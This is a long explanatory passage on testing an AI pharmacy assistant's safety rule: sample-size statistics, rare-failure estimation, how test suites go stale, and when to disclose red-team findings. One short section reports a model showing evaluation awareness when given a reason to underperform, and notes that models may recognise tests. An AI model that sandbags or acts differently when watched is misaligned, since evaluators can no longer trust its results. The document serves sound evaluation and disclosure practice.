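If an assistant always fails in one kind of situation out of 50 and never fails in the rest, its overall failure rate is 2%. A suite of 300 different situations would almost certainly include one where it fails. A suite that tests ten situations 30 times each would include one only 18% of the time, so the assistant would usually pass all 300 tests.

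Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n runs fall into groups of m near-copies, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any other runs) to 1 (always the same). With 30 situations in ten near-copies each, the 300 runs are worth 300 if ρ is 0, about 55 if it is 0.5, and only 30 if it is 1. The upper bound after a clean result could thus be 1.0%, about 5% or 9.5%. A clean run gives no clue to ρ, since all the results are identical. The engineers can estimate it by running the old version and checking whether its failures cluster.

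Two wordings with the same meaning can also carry very different risks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in seven million for the original to one in 700 for the riskiest rewording. Running the original hundreds of times would have revealed nothing about the riskier version. With 300 runs available, the pharmacy learns more from running 300 varied conversations once each than from running 30 conversations ten times each.

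Real customers may behave differently from the ones the writers imagine, even across 300 varied conversations. The live-service team can help make the conversations more realistic by supplying figures on how long customers talk and which medicines they mention, without sharing anyone's personal details.

### Rare failures and small samples

A bound of 1% may be too loose for a product with millions of users. A failure that happens once in a million queries will happen on average once a day in a service that handles a million queries daily.

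Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small models on the same 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. Errors by the automatic judge may account for some of that rise. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear to have produced a harmful one. Still, a single answer per request is a poor guide to what a model may write over thousands of attempts.

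Sampling 10,000 times per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from this unsafe version, and then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if 250 of 500 answers were harmful and each was 2,500 times less likely under the original model, the estimate would be 250 ÷ 2,500 ÷ 500, or one in 5,000. The method's estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

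The method depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the unsafe version seldom produces some kinds of failure, the estimate can become erratic or collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

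Nazeri and colleagues use a similar search for a different purpose. Their method adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true rate of harmful answers, as long as the judge labelled those answers correctly. The method can prove that a model is at least this dangerous for a given prompt, but not that the model is safe.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied even rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in very small models. Some existing methods estimated the probability as exactly zero, and others tended to overestimate it. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

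Another approach is to forecast risk from the worst cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, took the ten highest values and extended their trend to a much larger number of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, and the method assumes that later queries are of the same kind as the tested ones.

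Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, which the pharmacy doesn't have. It can still use the idea that risk is concentrated in a few queries. After running all 300 held-out cases once, it can rerun the 20 situations where the old version failed most often, 50 times each. Those runs are a poor measure of the average conversation, but a returning fault would probably show up in them first.

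### The threshold and the timetable

Management sets the release threshold before anyone sees the results, based on the harm it is prepared to risk. If 2,000 customers a month have long conversations about a child's medicine, a failure rate of 1.0% would mean 20 doses a month. Managers who can't accept that upper bound need a longer test. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

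| Severity | Tickets | Conversations per ticket | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 300 | 1.0% |
| High | 5 | 149 | 2.0% |
| Medium | 7 | 60 | 4.9% |
| Low | 3 | 30 | 9.5% |

If all 17 tickets lead to a repair, the full suite has 1,855 conversations, plus the permitted twins. One confirmed failure blocks the release if the ticket is critical or high, and reopens the ticket if it is medium or low. For the nurse's ticket, the assistant must also refuse no more than 15 of the 300 held-out twins.

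The reviewers confirm no case of the repaired version giving a dose in its 300 held-out conversations. The grader flags three, but the reviewers find that in each the assistant had shown the leaflet's complete table, which the policy allows.

The chain runs the full suite whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions or a filter, and when it loads a new set of leaflets. Because the supplier might also change something without notice, the chain runs 30 of the conversations every week. That sample would almost certainly reveal a return to the old failure rate of 30%, but would catch a rate of 2% only 45% of the time.

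Each run has to use the settings that customers get, including the temperature, which controls how much a model varies its answers. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### How a suite stops working

The most common worry is that engineers will train the model on the test cases. An engineer may paste a failed conversation into the standing instructions as an example of what to avoid. This is a sensible repair, but that conversation is no longer a useful test. The held-out set is meant to reveal this problem. Suppose a new version passes all 300 of the engineers' cases and fails six of the held-out ones. If the two sets were equally hard for it, all six failures would be in the held-out set only about once in 65 times, so the engineers have probably fitted the repair to their own cases.

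Held-out cases can also leak in other ways, such as through an email, a ticket comment or the supplier's records. If the contract lets the supplier train on customers' traffic, every run of the suite gives it test cases it can train on. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

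A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the model's reasoning in 52% of samples showed signs that it suspected an alignment evaluation, although it still answered correctly. The pharmacy's test cases should at least vary their opening sentences and use realistic names for children.

Other cases go stale. Their expected answers become wrong when the manufacturer changes the leaflet, the chain stops selling the medicine, or the policy's owner rewrites the clause. A stale case may fail a sound version, and people who get used to ignoring that failure may ignore a real one beside it. It may also keep passing even though no customer could have that conversation any more.

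Changing the grader can change the results even when the assistant stays the same, so the chain should test any new grader on the 200 labelled conversations and have it regrade the previous version's saved answers. METR did something similar when it expanded its task set and switched to new testing software. It announced the change and re-evaluated models with the new setup, which OpenAI cites as an example of good practice.

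The last fault is that managers lower the standard for a version after seeing its results. If the threshold is zero, a version with two failures in 300 doesn't pass, even if it's the day before launch and somebody argues that the rate is under 1%. Two failures in 300 are also compatible with a true rate of about 2.1%. Management can still release the version, but it must sign for the risk as it would for any unrepaired finding. Rerunning the suite until it passes also lowers the standard. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of a clean run of 300, but a 22% chance of getting at least one in five tries.

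### Renewing and retiring cases

A test set needs new cases to stay useful and some old ones to show whether earlier repairs have held. The pharmacy settles on these rules:

- Every confirmed finding, from a reviewer or a customer's complaint, adds a new family of cases within a month.
- A held-out case moves to the engineers' set as soon as one of them has seen it, and a reviewer writes a replacement.
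- Every six months, reviewers replace a quarter of the held-out cases. The current version runs on both the old and the new set once, so that a jump in the results isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.
- A case may retire if the policy no longer requires the behaviour, if the product can no longer produce the situation, or if the case is faulty or duplicates another.
- Two people sign each retirement, one of them from outside the product team, and nobody retires a case between a failed run and the release decision.

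A case that has passed many times is still worth keeping, because it can catch the failure if it returns. If the suite becomes too slow, old cases can run once a quarter instead of at every change. The saved conversations stay in the restricted store with the evidence for the tickets.

### What a fixed test can't find

Passing the suite shows, within the limits of the sample, that known failures haven't returned. A determined adversary looks for new failures and tries another approach after a refusal, while the suite repeats the approaches its writers thought of. The upper bound doesn't cover such an adversary, because it applies to conversations drawn in the same way as the test, and the adversary deliberately chooses unusual ones. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their forecasts of misuse to adversaries who don't adapt.

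An attacker can succeed through persistence alone, because even a rare failure becomes likely over hundreds of attempts. The pharmacy's charter concerns parents, not attackers, so a low failure rate is quite reassuring there. The same rate is much less reassuring for a company whose policy forbids help with weapons, because an adversary may need only one success.

Reviewers or customers find new failures through new searches. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that repeating a red-team exercise doesn't necessarily widen its coverage if the company assembles the team the same way each time. For its next exercise, the pharmacy chain should replace at least some of the six reviewers and withhold the suite from the new ones until they have explored the assistant on their own.

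## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

The pharmacy chain hides half of its test conversations from its own engineers, so it won't publish them on its website. But parents who use the assistant, the model's supplier, and other companies with products built on the same model all have good reason to ask how the test went, and they need different information. Parents want to know whether the assistant could have recommended the wrong dose for a child, and whether somebody has fixed the problem. The supplier needs the conversation in which the error occurred.

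People arguing about publication often treat these needs as one. Even if a company is right that publishing a working attack method would help attackers, that is rarely a reason to conceal that the failure happened, how serious it was or whether it is still unresolved.

### The recipe and the finding

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, in an idea that is dangerous even without the details, or in drawing attention to something people already know but haven't thought of using.

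Unlike a working recipe, which is a data hazard, a failure class is at most an idea hazard, and a weak one if its wording is general enough. Publishing "The dosing rule lapses in long conversations" gives an attacker almost no help, and it alerts parents and other pharmacies to a real danger.

Withholding the method doesn't always make a finding safe to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that even a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness. The developer can usually still disclose that a serious finding exists, who is checking the fix, and when it expects to say more.

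### The case for keeping recipes back

A prompt that gets past a language model's safety policy takes almost no skill to reuse, because anyone can paste it into a chat window. By contrast, exploiting a flaw in ordinary software usually requires writing or obtaining a program.

Fixes take time to reach every copy of a model, and some copies never get them. A company that hosts its own model can update it for everybody at once. If it has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can publish a safer version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Other companies may have built the old version into their products. Longpre and Appel point out that this often happens without the public's knowledge, which makes it hard to list every provider that would benefit from a report.

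According to Longpre and Appel, a system that resembles a flawed one often has the same flaw. If a finder publishes how to exploit a flaw as soon as the first company has repaired its model, other companies with similar models may be exposed without warning.

Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share* explains that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on those questions without being any better at new ones. Test writers can insert "canary strings", distinctive markers that help to detect such copying, but it is still difficult to keep public material out of training data. Withholding only a few questions gives little protection, because a developer can use the published ones to generate thousands of similar examples. The institute concludes that evaluators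 must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially.

### The case against secrecy

The company that decides what to withhold is usually the one that the finding would embarrass. Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's launch date. If nobody outside knows about a fault, the company can leave it unrepaired for a year with few consequences. The Belfer Center's researchers could find no documented, proportionate response to 154 of 179 serious published findings, and responses to unpublished findings are unlikely to be easier to check.

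A company that publishes only "one critical finding, now fixed" may be honest, but its readers can't reproduce the failure, judge whether the rating was fair or find out whether the repair covers close variants. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this complaint about the US government's secret evaluations of AI models. People who worry about safety get no real assurance, and others can suspect that a company won approval through political connections or because the evaluators ignored a critical flaw. The same suspicion arises when the government declares a model unsafe. Cato accepts that details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack should stay secret.

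Secrecy also slows defenders. A small company may have the same weakness in its product as a larger company but not belong to any trusted network, so it learns nothing from the larger company's test. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one developer when several are affected.

If six reviewers found a flaw in three weeks, thousands of hostile users could probably find it without help in a few months. Once they have, withholding the attack method only keeps it from people who would use it to build a defence.

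Much of this case supports publishing the findings, but not necessarily the attack recipe. But defenders sometimes need the recipe to fix a flaw, and outsiders sometimes need it to check the fix. Whether that justifies full publication depends partly on what attackers and companies do afterwards, and there is data on both from software security.

### Evidence from software security

Under full disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw publishes everything about it, even if no fix exists yet, partly to force the vendor to act. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first, often through a third party such as CERT/CC, a long-established American coordination centre.

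In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured attacks before and after software flaws became public. They used records from 11 million Windows computers whose owners ran Symantec's security software and had agreed to share data. One set of records listed the program files that users had downloaded since February 2008, including harmless ones. The researchers identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the old download records for those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, somebody had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

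They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which had no previously reported secret attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, and the longest lasted 30 months. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

This study has evidence for both sides of the debate. Attackers had used the flaws for most of a year before the public knew about them, so secrecy had protected nobody from those attackers. But 15 of the 18 flaws had each been used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers before publication, and far more attacks followed.

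The size of the increase is less certain than it looks. The researchers measured attacks before publication by downloads of malicious files and attacks afterwards by anti-virus detections, which come from different records. For four of the flaws, the count before publication was a single computer, so a hundred later attacks would count as a hundredfold rise. The study also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Its method could find only flaws that attackers had already discovered, so it can't show how often attackers find a flaw that defenders keep secret.

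*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws published through full disclosure with attacks on flaws published through more limited channels. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. According to a Temple University course summary, apparently of the same study, the total volume of attacks did not change, because attackers also moved on earlier. If so, the harm depends largely on whether defenders are ready for the earlier attacks.

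Publication also prompts vendors to patch sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, so a 10% chance would become nearly 24%. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, and the researchers suggest this may be because CERT/CC contacts vendors and analyses each flaw. The data are observational, so the flaws that people chose to publish may have differed from the rest.

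A rough calculation puts the two effects together. Suppose a vendor takes T days to repair a secret flaw and T − 29 days to repair a published one, and that publication multiplies the daily number of attacks by k. Immediate publication reduces the total number of attacks before the patch only if

k(T − 29) < T, or k < T ÷ (T − 29).

If a repair would take 60 days in secret, publishing everything at once is worthwhile only when k is below 1.94. The smallest increase that Bilge and Dumitras found was twofold, so on these figures it does more harm than good. Users who install patches late make the result worse.

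The calculation leaves out the strongest argument for disclosure: a vendor that expects publication may repair all its flaws faster, including those that nobody ever publishes. Setting a deadline for publication can create much of this pressure without releasing the attack method immediately. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that gives the vendor a protected period before disclosure. The length of this period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch, so a very short deadline may produce a bad repair.

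### Where the comparison fails

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns that conclusions from software security may not hold for AI research. In their framework, whether publication favours attackers or defenders depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether defenders have the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

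A patch to ordinary software usually closes the hole, so the published attack no longer works. A change to a language model's guardrails is more likely to lower the failure rate than to bring it to zero, and a reworded prompt may still get through. "We will publish once it is fixed" is therefore a vaguer promise for a language model. The company needs to define "fixed" in the ticket's closing condition and set a publication date that doesn't depend on the repair.

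A developer can change a hosted language model for all its users overnight, which makes it easier to defend in this respect than software that users have to patch themselves. Bilge and Dumitras note that many users put off installing patches. A short delay before publication may therefore be enough for a hosted model, though other providers whose models have the same flaw may need longer. No delay is long enough for every copy of released weights to be updated.

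The numbers don't transfer to language models either. The hundred-thousandfold rise concerns attacks on Windows software between 2008 and 2011, and the 29 days come from a 2006 study of software vendors. Symantec could count attacks because malicious files leave recognisable traces on millions of computers. A harmful conversation is recorded in one company's private logs, if at all, and the person who receives the answer may act on it much later or never. Publication probably does have both effects on language models, since attackers read publications and companies respond to pressure.

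The debate over what to publish applies only partly to the pharmacy, because its assistant endangers customers who mean no harm, and a warning helps them directly. A parent who has read that the assistant is unreliable in long conversations can call a pharmacist instead.

### Who learns what, and when

These considerations favour publishing the finding on a fixed timetable and releasing the instructions for reproducing it more slowly, to people who can act on them. Five audiences cover most cases.

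| Audience | What it gets | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company responsible for the flaw | The working recipe, every attempt and the exact settings | The same day for a critical finding, otherwise when the ticket opens | The reviewers, under the charter |
| Other affected providers | The failure class and a way to test for it, plus the recipe if they need it for a repair | As soon as there is good reason to think the flaw carries over | The finder or a coordinating body, after hearing the first company |
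| A government body | The finding and its likely harm, with the recipe on request | At once if lives are at risk, otherwise as the law or an agreement provides | The law where it applies, otherwise the person named in the charter |
| Vetted researchers | Methods, logs and selected recipes, under a confidentiality agreement | After the repair, or after a preset period | Someone outside the product team, using written criteria |
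| The public | A summary without recipes | After the repair, or on a fixed date if the repair is late | Management, with the independent reviewers free to add a dissent |

The second row is the hardest to put into practice, because the first company is reluctant to tell its competitors about its failures and the finder may not know whom else to tell. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and route them to model developers, sites that distribute models, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay before public disclosure and handle requests to extend it. CERT/CC's record with software vendors is some evidence that a coordinator helps, though a centre for AI flaws would have to reach many more kinds of company.

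Government bodies have to decide what to share with each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American AI safety institutes should share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. A company that reports a flaw to one government should ask who else may receive the report.

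The Frontier Model Forum's brief uses three tiers of disclosure for biological tests. The public gets the research question, the general method, the main results and the limitations. A trusted network of agencies, researchers and other developers gets detailed threat models and methods. Specific vulnerabilities stay with those responsible for the model's safety, such as its developer, and government agencies where appropriate. These vulnerabilities may be shared more widely once the developer has patched them, or after a preset time, for which the brief gives 12 months as an example. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. A year is a long time for a hosted model, which may be replaced sooner, but could be reasonable for dangerous biology.

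Under the brief, the tier can also depend on the result. If a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more detail made public so that others can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, its developer may publish only the overall level of risk. This makes sense for each report by itself, but when a developer that usually publishes ten pages publishes one paragraph, attackers can infer where to look. A developer that wants to avoid this has a reason to be brief every time. It can avoid both problems by fixing the format of the public summary in the charter, before anyone knows the results, and using the same headings whatever the reviewers find.

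### Two attempts at selective disclosure

The Canadian institute's July 2026 post recommends "selective disclosure", under which evaluators are as transparent as possible by default but withhold data sets that contain dangerous information, insights from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test questions that would lose their value if models trained on them. The post distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments, and the developer, and allows evaluators to send jailbreak methods securely to the last two.

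Its most practical advice is about what to publish in place of withheld material. An evaluator that can't release a set of questions about weapons can still explain how experts wrote and checked them, describe their subjects and format, and perhaps include an invented example. The evaluator also has to consider what a reader could infer by combining published details, because three facts about an attack that are harmless separately may be enough to reconstruct it.

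UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as a case for maximum transparency. The post does make transparency the default, but it leaves evaluators a lot of discretion. It sets no deadline for releasing withheld material and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the evaluator and the developer. Both institutes belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, does not cover red-teaming. Red teams will therefore have to write their own deadlines and rules for disputes.

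Feffer and colleagues faced the same choice on a smaller scale in their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions. Their automated attacks produced thousands of harmful answers, including one that explained how to make a poison. They say in their ethics statement that they cut this example off before the operative steps, leaving just enough to show that the model had supplied technical detail. They do not release the raw attacks and answers publicly, but researchers and the affected developers' safety teams can request them. The team promises to notify the developers of the five open-weight models before any release.

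They also consider how much their paper adds to what attackers already have. The attack method and the original instructions were public, so they think the new information is mainly the overall finding about instructions. They are right to consider this, and Shevlane and Dafoe similarly ask what attackers would have had anyway.

The paper's ethics statement has no criteria for deciding which requests to grant. Its reproducibility statement lists the raw attacks and answers among the supplementary material, which seems to contradict the decision not to release them. The supplement may be meant only for the paper's reviewers, and the reproducibility statement does refer readers to the ethics statement for the conditions of release. But readers can't tell from the two statements who receives which file. A list of files with the permitted audience for each would prevent this confusion and make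 it less likely that somebody uploads the wrong folder.

One of the study's smaller redactions is a good example to follow. The researchers don't name the commercial model they used to repeat the experiment, but they explain that they are withholding the name for the review process and will give it on formal publication. Readers therefore know what is missing, why, and for how long.

### The minimum public summary

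A company that tests its safety policy should be able to publish at least the following, even when it has to withhold every recipe:

- the charter, including the version tested, the hours spent and the instructions to reviewers, or a description of those instructions if the wording is dangerous;
- the failure classes;
- the number of findings at each level of severity, with the definition of each level;
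- the repair status of the findings: how many the company has fixed, who retested them, and how many are open, disputed or accepted as risks;
- what the company left out, the reason, who approved it and when they will look at it again.

The Canadian institute would add a statement of the evaluator's interests and of the uncertainty in any figure. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

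The last item on the list needs the most care. "Withheld for security reasons" could cover anything, whereas "We leave out four conversations because two other companies' products have the same weakness, and we will review this on 1 March" is specific enough for readers to hold the company to it. The second statement also reveals that two other products are vulnerable, so the company should warn their makers before publishing it.

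Before releasing the summary, the company can give a draft to a skilled tester who took no part in the exercise and let them use the product for an afternoon. If they reproduce a withheld failure and a second tester without the summary doesn't, the summary's description of that failure class probably reveals too much. With only one tester in each group, this is a rough check, but it may catch an obvious leak.

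### Confirming a finding that stays secret

When readers can't see the evidence, someone they trust can examine it for them, but this works only if that person sees enough. Bucknall and colleagues describe an overlap between the information each side wants to keep private and the information the other side needs. For example, the evaluator needs to know which version of a model it is testing, but the developer may fear that a precise description would reveal how it built the model. The researchers suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that identifies it and discloses nothing else. Without one, a developer could let the evaluator test a safe version and sell a different one.

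For a withheld finding, the check could go like this:

1. When the tickets open, the company makes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the complete file and publishes it or lodges it with the third party. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. If anyone changes a single word later, the new hash won't match.
2. Someone outside the product team chooses the third party, who signs a confidentiality agreement and gets the unredacted file.
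3. The third party asks the reviewers for their own list of findings and compares it with the company's.
4. The third party repeats the failure on the old version, then tries it and some close variants on the version that customers have.
5. The third party publishes a statement in its own words about what it read, what the company refused to show, and whether the public summary is a fair account of the file.

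The company should add a long random number to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise, if the file were short, an outsider could calculate the hashes of likely texts until one matched. The hash proves only that the text hasn't changed since that day, not that it was true or complete. The third party therefore needs the reviewers' list to check for findings that the company never recorded.

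A large developer may withhold too many findings for anyone to check them all, but a random sample can still catch inaccurate descriptions. Suppose the developer withholds 200 findings and has misdescribed ten of them. A third party that checks 45 at random has a 93% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the developer has misdescribed only one, the chance falls to 22.5%, so the third party should check every critical finding and sample the rest.

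The third party must also be free to disagree in public. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets it disclose when restrictions have affected its conclusions, and confirmation from a third party without a similar right is worth much less. Agreeing on a publication date in advance also helps, because readers can ask why if the date passes without a statement.

### What the law requires

Laws on publication mostly concern the developers of the largest models. None of the rules below would require the pharmacy chain to publish its test, though it might have to report a dangerous fault under medicines law or its contracts.

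Signatories of the European Union's code of practice publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models, as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report outlines the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. Companies may remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office receives the fuller documents.

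California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Each time, it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

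New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it broadly follows California's approach, in which developers publish their frameworks but can redact them on grounds such as trade secrets and public safety. Developers must report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

A developer could comply with all three without revealing how many red-team findings it has, how severe they are or how many remain open. The rules require summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can be accurate without those figures. California's rule on redactions is still a good one for any company to adopt voluntarily. Explaining a gap takes little effort, and because the company must keep the original, someone can check the explanation later.

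### The pharmacy's public summary

The pharmacy chain sends the nurse's conversation to the model's supplier in the week the ticket opens, because other customers' instructions may lose their effect in the same way as the chain's rule on children's doses. The chain also tells its trade association the failure class, so that other pharmacies can test their own assistants. It doesn't share the conversation with those pharmacies, because they can easily write a long one themselves.

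The chain releases the public summary once the new version has replaced the old one in every branch and app. It withholds details mainly to keep the regression tests useful, since it doesn't have to worry much about attackers. The company secretary decides on the redactions after hearing from the product team, and the outside reviewers can add a dissent.

The third party, a lecturer from a pharmacy school, reads the restricted file, compares it with the reviewers' own list and repeats a sample of the tests. Parents are the main readers, so the chain keeps the summary to one page and puts the charter and the instructions to reviewers in annexes.

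| Part | Published text |
|---|---|
| The test | Six reviewers spent 240 hours over three weeks testing a new version of the assistant. Most of the work concerned one rule: the assistant must not work out a prescription dose for a particular child, and must give the leaflet's information and refer the parent to a pharmacist. |
| The reviewers | Four came from outside the chain and two from its complaints department. The chain chose and paid them, but the product team did not. The outsiders decided how serious each finding was. |
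| Findings | 17 in all: 2 critical, 5 high, 7 medium and 3 low. |
| Critical findings | In 9 of 30 long test conversations, the assistant followed the rule at first and later gave a dose for one child. It also gave doses when a parent stated a child's age and weight but no name, a case that the old rule did not clearly cover. The new rule does. |
| Other findings | The assistant sometimes gave a child's dose in unusual circumstances, withheld leaflet information, failed to refer the parent or used words that a parent could misread. |
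| Repairs | The chain has fixed 15 findings, including all the critical and high ones, and independent reviewers have retested them. One medium finding is still open, with a due date in the annex. The chain has accepted one low finding as a risk for six months, and a member of management has signed for it. |
| Evidence for the main repair | The repaired assistant gave no dose for one child in 300 new long conversations. If customers' conversations are like these, the failure rate is probably below 1%. The assistant wrongly refused 14 of 400 permitted questions, compared with 12 before the repair. |
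| The previous version | It gave no such dose in 30 long conversations, but so short a test could miss a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Parents who have had a child's dose from the assistant should check it with a pharmacist. |
| What is missing | The test conversations, because publishing them would spoil future tests, and one paragraph about the model, because it contains the supplier's trade secrets. The company secretary approved both omissions and will review them in six months. |
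| Outside check | A pharmacy lecturer has read everything, including the missing parts. Her own statement is in the annex, and the chain could not edit it. |
| Reporting a problem | Customers can report a worrying answer to any branch or through the app. For urgent advice about a child, they should call a pharmacist or a doctor. |
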